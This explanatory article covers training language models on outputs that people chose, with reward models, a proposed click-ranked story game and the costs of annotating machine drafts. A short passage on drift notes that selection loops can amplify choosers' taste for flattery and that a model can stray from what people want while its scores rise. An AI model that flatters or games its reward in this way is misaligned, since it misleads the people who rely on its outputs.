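# Training language models on their own outputs after people have chosen the good ones

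## How people's choices turn a model's outputs into training data

Training on chosen outputs is a family of methods for improving a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model generates several texts, called candidates, in response to the same request. A chooser, who may be a paid annotator, an expert or an ordinary user, then indicates which candidate is best. A candidate that the chooser keeps is called a chosen output. Developers use the record of the choice to adjust the model, and can then repeat the procedure with the adjusted model.

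Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces training on human preferences to work from 2017, in which people compared clips of Atari video games and a program learned from their choices. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. OpenAI later used a later version of the method to train ChatGPT. Developers now combine it with several other kinds of training, and AI models do much of the judging that people once did.

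### A model as a distribution over texts

A language model represents text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given any stretch of text, it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these probabilities for each of its tokens. If a model gives "sat" a probability of 0.2 after "The cat", and "down" a probability of 0.3 after "The cat sat", then the continuation "sat down" has a probability of 0.06. A language model is therefore a probability distribution over texts, and a prompt (the text a user supplies) narrows it to a distribution over possible replies.

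Sampling means drawing one text from that distribution. The computer picks the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the text ends. Because the choice is random, the same prompt yields different candidates on different draws. A setting called temperature controls how varied they are. Setting it below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely.

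Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a huge body of text. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, more specific dataset, which adjusts the model's weights to make similar text more probable. Lambert shows the difference with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". A large model without fine-tuning gave George W. Bush's name, then continued with scraps of web pages about gambling law and the calendar. A fine-tuned model answered in two sentences and stopped.

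### The selection loop

The repeated procedure has four steps:

1. Generate: the model samples several candidates for a prompt.
2. Show: a system puts some or all of them before a chooser.
3. Choose: the chooser keeps, rejects, ranks or edits them.
4. Retrain: developers adjust the model using the choices, and the adjusted model generates the next candidates.

Take a Reddit post that *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) reproduces from a standard collection of posts for summarising. The writer has a small new cat, Luna, and a fifth-floor flat in New York with no air conditioning. The windows stay open behind child bars, and Luna has just slipped between the bars and walked out onto a narrow ledge. Suppose that a model, asked for a one-sentence summary, generates these four (invented here for illustration):

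- A: My new cat squeezed through the window bars and walked along a ledge five floors up.
- B: I have a lovely little cat named Luna.
- C: My cat got out of the window and I need advice.
- D: My cat fell from a fifth-floor window.

The system shows the chooser all four summaries, and the chooser picks A. The system then saves the prompt, the four summaries and the letter A as a record called a preference comparison. The record doesn't include the reason for the choice or how much better A was. A may not even be good, since the chooser would still have picked one if all four were bad. Retraining then makes the model more likely to produce summaries like A for this post and, if the effect generalises, for other posts.

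Ziegler and colleagues used this four-way format because reading the prompt takes effort, and offering more options per prompt makes better use of that effort. They asked for choices instead of numerical scores because people in early trials struggled to score consistently. Choices are also noisy. When the researchers compared sets of four themselves, on summaries and on a task about positive tone, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. They agreed with the hired labelers 46% of the time on the Reddit summaries and 38% on tone. Because a single choice is weak evidence, the method needs thousands of them.

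People can choose only among the original model's outputs, or they can keep choosing among new outputs as the model changes. Ziegler and colleagues compared the two approaches. For summaries, labelers preferred the model trained with continued choices over the one trained only on choices among the original model's outputs 71% of the time. For simpler tasks of continuing a text in a given style, new outputs made no clear difference. Continuous collection was also hard to run. In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the same team describes a delay of about 30 minutes between sampling a text and receiving a label, which left little time to check the labels. The team recommended alternating between large batches of labels and rounds of training.

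### Two meanings of "select"

People use "select" for two steps of the loop. A person selects what to keep at the choosing step, and the system may select what to ask about at the showing step. When the system does this to learn as much as possible from each judgement, it is called active selection.

A chooser picks the best text, while an active system picks the comparison whose outcome it can least predict. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) bases its method on the idea that near-ties are the most informative pairs to ask about. For the cat post, such a system would ask about B against C if it rated them about equal, and would skip A against D because it can already predict the answer. Two equally poor summaries can make a useful question even though neither is a good example to imitate.

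A loop can have human choice without active selection, or the reverse. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) describes an example of the first. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for a prompt, the user asks for a larger version of the one they like, and a public dataset called JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures. No algorithm arranges the options to learn from users' choices.

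In the *ActiveDPO* (2025) experiments, by contrast, an algorithm decides which pairs need a label, but a model that the researchers had trained on earlier human judgements labels the newly generated answers, because paying annotators in every round would have cost too much. *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* likewise used GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, as the judge. Such experiments can show that choosing questions well reduces the number of labels needed. They provide less evidence about how people would answer those questions, and people are presumably least consistent when two answers are nearly tied.

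### From a choice to a change in the model

Developers can use the cat comparison in several ways, and the main ones differ in what they do with the losers.

The simplest method is to train only on the winner. Summary A joins the training set without B, C and D, and fine-tuning proceeds as it would on any other text. Nothing in this procedure marks D as false. JourneyDB works this way, keeping only the enlarged pictures. Rejection sampling is similar, but a scoring model instead of a person picks from perhaps 10 to 30 candidates per prompt. Lambert gives a small example with five prompts and four scored candidates each. Keeping the best candidate for every prompt yields one text per prompt. Keeping the five highest scores overall yields two texts for the third prompt and none for the fifth, whose best candidate scored only 0.6. The selection rule therefore also affects which subjects the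 next model trains on.

Another way is to train on the contrast between the winner and the losers. The best-known method is direct preference optimization (DPO), from 2023. Given a pair such as A and D, it adjusts the model to widen the gap between the winner's probability and the loser's, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. DPO targets only this gap, and Lambert points out that both probabilities often fall during training, with the loser's falling further. The model can therefore learn the preference and still become less likely to produce the text the chooser liked.

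The third way uses a reward model, which is trained on people's judgements to predict how highly they would rate a text. It is usually a language model altered to output a single number. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, then trains the original model to score well. The original model samples a text, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring texts more probable. People's chosen outputs are used to train the reward model, and the original model need not imitate them. Because the reward model can score new texts that no person has read, a small number of choices can support training on many more texts. Ziegler and colleagues collected 5,000 choices for each style task and trained on two million sampled texts. According to OpenAI, labelers preferred the results to the original model's text 88% of the time for positive tone and 86% for vivid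 description, though the same labelers' choices had trained the reward model.

#### The Bradley–Terry model

To fit a reward model, developers need a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each candidate has a hidden quality score and that the better candidate usually, but not always, wins. If A has score a and C has score c, then

P(A preferred to C) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(c)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − c)))

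where exp(a) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power a. Give A a score of 2 and C a score of 1. The formula then predicts that choosers prefer A about 73% of the time. Against D, with a score of 0, A wins about 88% of the time. Training works backwards from the choices, adjusting the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The same rule covers a choice among four candidates. The probability of choosing each one is its exp(score) divided by the sum of exp(score) for all four. With scores of 2 for A, 1 each for B and C, and 0 for D, choosers would pick A 53% of the time, B and C 20% each, and D 7%.

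The predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score changes none of the predictions, so a high score does not mean that a text is good in any absolute sense. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, treats the reward model as a proxy and the Bradley–Terry formula as a local approximation to a more complicated process of judging. The recorded choices do not determine what the score should be for texts unlike those that people compared.

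#### KL divergence

Developers also need to measure how far training has moved a model, and they can use Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to do this. They estimate it by sampling many texts from the new model. For each text, they subtract the logarithm of its probability under the old model from the logarithm of its probability under the new one, and then they average these differences. The result is in nats when the logarithms are natural. KL divergence is zero when the two models have identical distributions, and it grows as the new model concentrates on texts that the old one would rarely have produced.

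Suppose a model could write only the four cat summaries, each with probability 25%, and many choosers saw all four and picked in the proportions above. A model that learned to reproduce the winners would write A 53% of the time and D 7% of the time. Its KL divergence from the old model would be about 0.22 nats. If it wrote only A, the divergence would be 1.39 nats.

RLHF normally subtracts a penalty from the reward in proportion to this divergence. Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty partly because their reward model had learned from choices among texts close to the original model's, and its scores become unreliable as the model being trained moves away from those texts. The penalty also helped to keep the text coherent.

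### Two claims about the loop

The case for the loop rests on the claim, which Lambert offers as an intuition, that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. If so, an hour of a person's time should yield more useful training data when spent judging candidates than writing texts. But someone still has to read the candidates, computers have to generate them, and Lambert estimates that a serious effort to collect human preference data costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. A fair test has to count writing time, labels and computing, and compare results of similar quality.

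The case against it is that repeated choosing makes models drift. In the cat example, a single round doubled the share of the favourite summary, and the next round would start from that larger share. Ferbach and colleagues proved that in an idealised loop where a model trains only on chosen outputs, its average reward climbs to the maximum and its outputs lose diversity. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) states that when people's choices are the only source of new data, an item with even a slight advantage eventually dominates. Some researchers call such a loss of variety model collapse, a term with several competing definitions. Drift can also mean that the loop amplifies the choosers' errors, such as a preference for flattery, or that the model moves away from what people want while its scores keep rising.

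In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) argue that the narrowing is not inevitable. They prove that choosing by several different standards preserves diversity under certain conditions. All of these results concern mathematical models of choosers, and experiments are needed to show how far they apply to language models and the people who judge them.

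## A proposed story game whose players' choices rank and improve the text

AI Dungeon is a text game in which a language model acts as a Dungeons & Dragons game master. The player types any action and the model continues the story. Nick Walton, then a student at Brigham Young University, released the first version in April 2019, using GPT-2. That version listed four generated actions for the player to pick from, according to *2019*, a history of the game from 50 Years of Text Games. Walton replaced the list with free typing later that year. In June 2020 his company, Latitude, added GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model, for paying subscribers.

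Gwern Branwen's 2021 essay *Choose-Your-Own-Adventure AI Dungeon Games* proposed bringing back the list of choices and having all players share the same stored text. It reports no trial. The design includes every step of the selection loop, with ordinary players making the choices, but most of the expected savings come from reusing text and would exist without any training.

### How the game would work

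Branwen starts from three problems with AI Dungeon. The game runs the model on every turn, so a very active player can cost the operator scores of dollars a month. Quality is also uneven. The best of 20 candidate replies may be good while the other 19 range from dull to terrible, and few players have the patience or money to generate 20 for every turn. Finally, beginners don't know what to type, so they write something like "Hello, I am a human", find the reply boring and quit.

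The proposed game would work as follows:

1. Generate: the model writes an opening scene and about five actions the player could take.
2. Store: the game saves each page in a database. When a player picks an action, the game fetches the page it leads to, and runs the model only if no one has gone there before.
3. Choose: players click on the actions they like, and the game counts the clicks.
4. Drop: actions that few players choose fall off the list, and new ones replace them. Players can also vote, ask for more options or write their own.
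5. Train a ranker: developers use the choices to train a reward model, which can screen new options before any player sees them.
6. Train a better generator: developers use the choices to make the model itself more likely to write good options.

Storing continuations is useful because players choose from a fixed list. If they could type anything, each page might have tens of thousands of continuations, and two players would rarely reach the same one.

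A simple web application could handle the first four steps, but the last two are harder. In a footnote, Branwen reports that OpenAI's reinforcement learning method needed several models that used a lot of memory, and that it gave relatively poor results. He suggests writing the ranked choices out as text and fine-tuning the model on that text as usual.

Branwen also expects players to make up for the model's poor memory by avoiding options that contain contradictions, such as a character changing sex in the middle of a scene. This should work for the listed actions, which players read before they click, but less well for the page that follows, which they see only afterwards. A click on "mind-meld with the space octopus" shows that the idea attracted a player, but doesn't measure the quality of the resulting scene. Measuring that would require votes, or a record of whether players carried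 on or turned back.

### Savings from stored text

The cost of generation follows from one multiplication:

average cost per page view = share of views that need a new page × cost of generating a page

If 95% of views are of stored pages, only 5% need the model, and the generation cost falls twentyfold. At 99% it falls a hundredfold. The operator could spend the saving on quality by generating more candidates for each new page. At 95%, generating 20 candidates per new page would cost the same per view as generating one for every view without storage.

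Storage is cheap. Branwen allows about a kilobyte per page, so a server with ten terabytes free, which cost about $50 a month to rent in 2021, could hold 10 billion pages. By then, AI Dungeon had recorded about a billion turns in 50 million adventures, an average of 20 each (the essay mistakenly gives 200). The main expense is generating the pages, which is highest at the start, when the database is nearly empty.

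The database greatly reduces costs only if many players follow the same few paths. Branwen's estimates of tree size assume two or three options per page, and with five the tree grows much faster. Suppose a million players each take 20 turns from the same opening. If they spread evenly across five options on every page, about 61% of views would need a new page, and the cost would fall by only about 40%. If they used just two of the five options, about 8% of views would need a new page, and the cost would fall to about a twelfth.

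### Savings from players' choices

The clicks also save money, because players provide them for free while developers usually pay annotators. In the nearest experiment, which predates the proposal, Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2020) built a free game in which more than 13,000 people played fantasy characters and talked to a model. *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning* reports that the researchers paid only for advertising, which cost about a fifth as much per line of dialogue as crowdworkers would have. Training a model to the same accuracy at picking the right next line from 20 cost over eight times as much with crowdworkers' data.

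However, these savings came from text that players wrote themselves. When Shuster and colleagues trained on the model's lines from the same conversations, accuracy was 74%, compared with 86% for the players' lines. Nobody had selected the model's lines, so the comparison doesn't show how well training would have worked on outputs that people had chosen. Adding game data to the training set also raised the share of players who went on to another round by only 1.3 percentage points, from a base of roughly 70%.

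Players' behaviour can be a poor measure of accuracy even when it measures fun well. In one comparison, a larger model contradicted itself and went off topic less than a smaller one, yet players were 3.2 points less likely to continue after talking to it. Crowdworkers who tested both models marked the larger one's lines as repetitive or boring more than twice as often.

### Later games that tried parts of the idea

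Several later games use some of the same steps, but none of those described here combines stored pages, ranking by players and retraining on their choices.

The clearest test of storage is *Infinite Craft*, a browser game that Neal Agarwal released in January 2024. Players combine two things, such as fire and water, to make a third. The game generates a result the first time anyone tries a pair and stores it in a database, so every later player who tries that pair gets the same result. Agarwal told PC Gamer that he used Meta's Llama 2 model to generate results for new combinations (*This browser-based endless crafting game starts you off with fire and water*). Storage suits this game especially well because a result depends only on the two ingredients. Far fewer players can share a page of a story, because it depends on everything that came before it.

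*WHAT-IF* (2024) describes a system that uses GPT-4 to write a whole branching story, with two decisions at each point, before players move through it. Votara's maker says on Product Hunt's *Votara* page that readers vote on what happens next, an AI model writes the consequences, and the winning choice becomes a permanent part of the story.

AI Dungeon has adopted parts of the loop while still letting players type freely. AI Dungeon's *How are AI responses generated?* (2023) explains that the server ranks several responses, returns the best and often keeps the others in case the player asks for a retry. Latitude's *What is “Improve the AI”?* (2024) describes an optional setting under which players sometimes choose the best of several responses and the company logs the model's inputs and outputs. A June 2026 post, *How Caching and Optimized Context Works*, describes saving the model's internal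 calculations on a story's text so that it needn't repeat them. The model still writes a new reply every turn, but Latitude used the savings to let it take in up to twice as much of each story.

### A feedback loop without retraining

Branwen notes that players are lazy and will favour the first option, especially if they expect the best one to be first. He suggests exploiting this by putting the option that leads to a carefully prepared plot at the top. But the game would also use clicks to decide which options are good.

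Suppose a page lists five equally good actions, and 40% of players take whichever is first while 15% take each of the others. After 1,000 visits, the first has about 400 clicks and the rest about 150 each. If the game sorts by clicks, the first option stays on top and its lead grows, and one of the others will eventually drop off the list. A ranker trained on these clicks would score the first option higher only because it was listed first. Retraining the generator on the same data could carry the error into new text.

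A branch that takes the lead by luck may end up with better writing, because more players visit its pages and the game tests and replaces more of the options there. Branwen also imagines fans following a streamer through the story, in which case thousands of clicks could reflect one person's decision.

#### The music-market experiment

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) measured how strong such a loop can be when no model is learning. The experiment offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, recruited mostly through a website for teenagers. Participants chose songs to listen to, rated them and could then download them.

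The researchers assigned a fifth of participants to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. They divided the rest among eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where participants also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads, so differences between the worlds could show how much a song's success depended on chance.

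In the first experiment each person saw the songs in a grid in random order. In the second, the eight worlds had a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, while the independent group had a column in random order. Salganik and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all songs have equal shares of the downloads and approaches 1 when one song has nearly all of them. They measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's share between two worlds. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, list the results:

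| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality, independent group | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Inequality, worlds with download counts | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Unpredictability, independent group | 0.5 points | 0.4 points |
| Unpredictability, worlds with download counts | 0.8 points | 1.27 points |

The average song had a share of about 2.1%, so a typical gap of 1.27 percentage points between worlds is large. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Comparisons between the experiments are less reliable than those within each one, because Experiment 2 changed the layout as well as the order and its participants included many more women.

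Salganik and Watts (2009) found similar results with a very different group of participants. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a 2008 follow-up with 12,207 people, inverted the songs' true popularity, and for most songs the false popularity became real over time. Explicit votes have a similar weakness. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment by Muchnik and colleagues on more than 100,000 website comments, in which adding one fake upvote made later upvotes more likely. Fake downvotes had no lasting net effect, because other users also upvoted those comments more.

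More data might not solve the problem. Krumme and colleagues built a model of the second music experiment and ran it for 100,000 listens instead of 2,500. Unpredictability fell to about 1% of its earlier value without download counts, but only to 0.83 points with them, although the simulated listeners found more songs they wanted to download.

### Separating quality from position and popularity

Krumme and colleagues also found that position and download counts affected which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. In the story game, clicking on an action is like choosing a song to try. A player's behavior after reading the next page is more like the decision to download, and may be better evidence of quality. However, the finding comes from a market of anonymous strangers, and a streamer's fans might well let loyalty affect both decisions.

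The simplest remedy for position bias is to shuffle the options for each player, so that over many visits each option appears first about equally often. The game would also have to hide the click counts, because visible counts can increase inequality even when the order is random, as they did in the first music experiment.

The game should also rank options by click rate instead of total clicks. An old option with 2,500 clicks from 10,000 views has a rate of 25%, while a new one with 70 clicks from 200 views has 35%. Sorting by total clicks would place the new option far below the old one before many players had seen it.

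If shuffling every page is undesirable, developers can estimate the effect of position and remove it. The Bradley–Terry rule for several options then gains an extra term:

P(option i chosen) = exp(qᵢ + bᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(qⱼ + bⱼ)

Here q is an option's quality, b is the advantage of its place on the list, and the sum covers all the options on the page. Suppose shuffled pages show that first place attracts four times as many clicks as last place. If option A, in first place, gets only three times as many clicks as option B, in last place, B is probably better. A ranker that fits both q and b can rank B higher, while one that uses only click counts would rank A higher.

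Showing people what is popular can still be useful. *The Benefits of Social Influence in Optimized Cultural Markets* proves, for a mathematical model of the music market, that popularity information always increases expected downloads if the site orders songs by estimated performance, based on each song's appeal, quality and the visibility of its position. But the order that pleases most players may not yield the cleanest training data. The story game could show its best options first to most visitors, shuffle them for perhaps one in ten, and train the ranker only on the shuffled pages.

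## Choosing and correcting machine drafts instead of writing from scratch: quality and cost

Players in the proposed story game would mostly click on model-written text. Researchers who build datasets ask paid workers to do more with a machine's draft, such as label, correct or discard it, or explain what is wrong with it. They expect this to take less time per example than writing from scratch, whereas active selection aims to reduce the number of judgements needed. Some also hope for more varied examples, because crowdworkers who write thousands of them tend to repeat a few patterns.

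### When choosing is cheaper than writing

Suppose a person takes r seconds to read a candidate, accepts a fraction a of the candidates and spends e seconds editing each one they accept. On average they must read 1/a candidates to find one worth keeping. If writing a text of the same quality would take w seconds, choosing is cheaper when

r/a + e < w

Suppose a person takes 20 seconds to read each candidate, accepts one in five and edits none of them. Each accepted text then takes 100 seconds, compared with perhaps 240 to write one from scratch. The two methods take the same time when the acceptance rate is r/(w − e), where r is the time to read a candidate, w the time to write a text and e the time to edit an accepted one. Here that rate is 20/240, or about 8%. If each accepted text also needed a minute of editing, it would take 160 seconds and the break-even rate would rise to 11%.

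Better models raise a and lower e, but someone still has to read the text. When reading includes checking facts, r can be most of the work.

The rule treats everyone's time as equally expensive. It also leaves out set-up work, such as writing guidelines, whose cost is spread over all of a project's texts. The acceptance rate depends partly on the project's standards, since a project can always raise it by accepting worse text.

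### Labelling examples that GPT-3 wrote

Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) used machine drafts to build *WANLI*, a dataset for natural language inference. In this task, a program decides whether one short text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "1 percent of the seats were vacant" implies "99 percent of the seats were occupied".

The researchers started from MultiNLI, a collection of about 393,000 examples for which crowdworkers had written the second text. They then worked in four stages:

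1. Find hard examples. They trained a classifier on MultiNLI and picked the quarter of examples on which its confidence in the right answer varied most during training. To each they added four examples that had the same label and that the classifier represented in a similar way.
2. Generate. They gave each group of five to GPT-3 as a pattern and asked for more of the same kind. The seat example came from a group that included a sentence about the chance of defective parts. This stage produced 372,404 drafts.
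3. Filter. Software removed obvious failures, most of which simply repeated the first text as the second. It then kept the half on which versions of the classifier saved at different points in training disagreed most.
4. Review. Two crowdworkers independently read each of 118,724 drafts. They gave it a label, and could also revise or discard it.

The project discarded about 9% of the examples workers reviewed, leaving a dataset of 107,885. Only 3.5% of these contain a revision. Liu and colleagues kept a revision only if both workers had revised the example, because workers who revised freely often simplified the examples and brought back the stock patterns of older datasets.

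The discard rate was low partly because workers supplied the labels. GPT-3 often failed to reproduce the relationship shown in its examples, especially contradiction. The seed examples were evenly balanced, but workers labelled only 15% of the results as contradictions. A draft that failed as a contradiction could still be a good example of another relationship, so workers could relabel it and keep it. This is rarely possible in tasks where the draft has to be correct.

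#### Results against the larger human-written set

Liu and colleagues trained copies of RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model, on each dataset. The copy trained on WANLI did better than the one trained on MultiNLI on all eight test sets from other sources, although MultiNLI is almost four times larger. It scored 89% against 78% on HANS, which tests whether models rely on shared words, and 41% against 32% on Adversarial NLI, which people wrote to fool models. The smallest gains were just under two points. On MultiNLI's own test examples, however, the WANLI copy scored 80% against 90%.

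Training on WANLI also worked better than training on an equally large set of MultiNLI's most ambiguous examples, so choosing hard examples from the old data can't explain the whole gain. But the researchers did not ask people to write new examples from the same hard patterns. The machine drafts may have been better than what crowdworkers would have written from those patterns, or the patterns may account for most of the gain.

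Generating the drafts cost $678. Workers earned 12 cents per judgement, or about $28,500 for two judgements on every draft. Each finished example therefore cost about 27 cents, nearly all of it workers' pay. The median worker earned $22.72 an hour, which implies about 19 seconds per judgement and 42 seconds of work per finished example. Liu and colleagues give no matching figure for writing examples from scratch, so their data can't show which method costs less.

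### Editing generated biographies

Labelling a pair of sentences is quick, but Yuan, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2021), in *SynthBio*, tried the same approach on longer texts. They wanted a test set for programs that turn a table of facts about a person into a biography. The standard dataset, WikiBio, takes its tables and biographies from Wikipedia, and the biographies often contain facts missing from the tables. It also describes real people, so a model may have already learned facts about them from its training data.

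The new dataset describes fictional people instead. Software chose each person's occupation, gender, nationality and birth date, and a language model filled in the rest of the table. Paid raters corrected the table, the model wrote three biographies from it, and raters corrected those too. They had to remove anything the table did not support and add facts the model had left out.

Raters discarded only 2% of the tables but 43% of the biographies, and they edited 97% of the biographies they kept. The average biography was 234 words before review and 112 words in the final set, which has 4,692 biographies of 2,249 people. In a separate evaluation, raters gave the final set 3.75 out of 4 for sticking to the facts in the table, compared with 2.5 for WikiBio. The biographies mentioned 86% of the facts in their tables, compared with 44% for WikiBio. This shows that the edited text was better than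 text collected automatically from the web, but not that it was better than what paid writers would have produced.

Raters spent an average of 239 seconds on each biography. If that average includes the discarded ones, each finished biography took about seven minutes, not counting the 154 seconds spent on each table. Choosing saved time only if writing 112 words from a finished table takes longer than that, and a practised writer might well be faster. Yuan and colleagues didn't time anyone writing. They cited earlier evidence that editing is faster, but wrote that the trade-offs between cost and quality still needed rigorous study.

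### Retraining on corrected replies to hate speech

Unlike those two projects, a group of researchers working on counter-speech retrained the model that wrote their drafts. Counter-speech is a calm, factual reply to a hateful message, and charities train people to write it.

The group's first study, *Generating Counter Narratives against Online Hate Speech* (Tekiroğlu, Chung and Guerini, 2020), involved no retraining. GPT-2 wrote pairs of hateful messages and replies, which five experts from a charity accepted, edited or discarded. The experts accepted 45%, some after editing, and needed an average of 76 seconds per usable pair. Writing without drafts took 480 seconds per pair, but that figure came from an earlier project, whose writers may have differed in skill or standards. The gap leaves room for some error, since each accepted pair would have taken about 170 seconds even if the 76 seconds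 applied to every pair the experts read.

Tekiroğlu and colleagues also tested whether cheaper readers could save the experts' time. Two non-experts scored each draft, and under the strictest rule only drafts that both called suitable went to the experts. Expert time fell to 49 seconds per pair, but only one draft in ten passed. Finding each passing draft took about 703 seconds of non-expert time, more than writing a reply from scratch. The filter would pay for itself only if an expert's hour cost at least 26 times as much as a non-expert's. Generic replies such as "This is not true" were also more likely to pass, because two readers can easily agree on them.

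#### Four rounds of retraining

Fanton, Bonaldi and colleagues (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop for Data Collection*, turned this procedure into a selection loop. They trained GPT-2 on 880 pairs from 20 charity workers and had it generate new ones. After two weeks of training, three interns reviewed the new pairs until they had accepted 620. The researchers then retrained GPT-2 on everything collected so far and repeated the process three more times, collecting 500 pairs in each round.

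Editing effort is the number of word changes divided by the length of the text. Above about 0.4, editing is roughly as much work as rewriting. Novelty falls as new pairs share more words with earlier ones, and the repetition rate rises as the same phrases recur within a round.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted unchanged | 1.5% | 1.9% | 5.7% | 10.9% |
| Accepted after editing | 35.8% | 34.0% | 47.1% | 50.1% |
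| Discarded | 62.7% | 64.1% | 47.3% | 39.0% |
| Editing effort | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Novelty against all earlier pairs | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Repetition rate | 3.8 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 8.0 |

Retraining made the reviewers' work easier. They read 2.7 candidates for each accepted pair in the first round and 1.6 in the last, and they changed less of what they kept. Fanton and colleagues don't report how much time this saved. The reviewers worked at most two or three hours a day for 18 weeks, but that upper limit is too loose to show whether they spent less than 480 seconds per pair.

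Some of the improvement came from simpler text. The pairs that reviewers accepted unchanged were shorter than the others, and the reviewers described them as somewhat stereotyped, with replies like "you cannot say this about an entire religion". The range of subjects also narrowed. By the fourth round, more than half of the pairs were about Muslims, and the shares about Jews, migrants and disabled people had shrunk.

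Counting word changes can also understate how much an edit matters. One draft answered a claim that Jews were responsible for the 9/11 attacks by blaming "Muslims" instead. The reviewer changed that word to "al Qaeda extremists", so the reply no longer countered prejudice against Jews with prejudice against Muslims.

Bonaldi, Dellantonio and colleagues extended the approach to whole conversations in *Human-Machine Collaboration Approaches to Build a Dialogue Dataset for Hate Speech Countering* (2022). Experts corrected the output of 19 set-ups to produce more than 3,000 dialogues.

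### Experts as editors and critics in 2026

GPT-2 and GPT-3 are several generations old, and reviewers now start from much better drafts. Martone, Bonaldi and Guerini (2026), in *Assisted Counterspeech Writing at the Crossroads of Hate Speech and Misinformation*, used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to answer messages that were both hateful and false. They gave it fact-checking articles, charities' reports or both to work from. Twenty-three fact-checkers and charity workers reviewed 324 replies and left about 40% unchanged. In the GPT-2 experiment, reviewers left at most 11% unchanged in each of the first four rounds.

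The reviews still took about eight minutes each, or 44 hours in total. Tekiroğlu and colleagues used the same figure, 480 seconds, for writing without help. The tasks are too different to compare directly, because the 2026 reviewers also checked each reply against its sources and marked the passages that supported it. But the result shows that reading can take up most of the time even when many drafts need no changes, since the experts had to check every draft to find the 40% that were fine. Preparing the guidelines, sources and hateful messages took another five person-months, though some of that work would have been necessary without a model.

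The editing improved the text. For the most heavily edited replies, evaluators preferred the edited version 68% of the time for following the guidelines and 63% of the time for sounding natural. They often disagreed about individual replies, and the comparison provides little evidence about lightly edited ones.

Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026), in *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, had a model do the editing as well. They collected 520 requests for business briefs about companies, each with three machine-written drafts. Finance professionals chose the best draft and wrote what they liked about it and what would improve it. One version of the system used these comments to rewrite the best draft. Another received only the votes and had to infer what the experts wanted.

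In a blind test, 100 other professionals rated both kinds of rewrite above the original winners, with most of the gain among the weaker drafts. They rated the two kinds about equally overall. Rewrites based on written comments made improvements that drew more on financial knowledge, while those based only on votes were better at cutting irrelevant material. Writing comments takes longer than voting, so it is worth testing whether a project needs them for every text.

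Ling and colleagues designed the questions to take less than five minutes per request. Their 411 experts supplied 3,853 critiques, or about seven per request, so each brief could take up to 37 minutes of expert time. An expert might take longer than that to research and write one. But the blind test compared the rewritten drafts only with the original drafts, so it can't show whether they are as good as briefs that experts write themselves.

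### Which savings researchers have timed

A fair test compares similar people doing the same task with and without drafts. *Models in the Loop* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021) came closest. Crowdworkers, each randomly assigned to one of 20 set-ups, wrote questions about Wikipedia passages and marked the answers. Most set-ups included a model that suggested questions on request. Other workers checked the results, and each set-up produced 2,000 valid examples.

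Without help, the median question took 57.2 seconds. With suggestions that the model rated as most likely, it took 37.5 seconds, a saving of 34%. Workers in the assisted groups could ignore the tool, and on average they asked for less than one suggestion per question. The saving therefore comes from having drafts available when useful, not from starting every question with one.

Workers' speed depended on what the system suggested. When it offered questions that another model was unsure how to answer, workers took 63.1 seconds, longer than with no help. In other set-ups, workers earned a bonus for questions that a question-answering model got wrong. They took 61.5 seconds without help, and suggested questions slowed them down in six of nine set-ups. When the system also suggested the answer, they became faster in every set-up, with a best time of 38.5 seconds.

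Assistance also raised the share of workers' questions that were valid and fooled the model, from 1.9% without help to 9.5% in the best set-up. The effect on training was mixed. Bartolo and colleagues trained one model on 2,000 examples from the fastest bonus set-up and another on the same number of unaided examples. The model trained on assisted examples scored 6.1 and 3.8 points higher on the two hardest tests, but between 1.2 and 3.3 points lower on the other three. Whether the 37% reduction in time per question is worthwhile therefore depends on what the model will be used for.

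Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, found no time saving on a more subjective task, although they had predicted that suggestions would make people faster. They asked 410 crowdworkers to label excerpts from community conversations, mostly about COVID-19 vaccination in New York. Workers on the New York excerpts took 54 seconds without suggestions and between 66 and 91 seconds with them. Some of the extra time may have been spent on a question about how helpful the suggestions were, which only the assisted groups answered.

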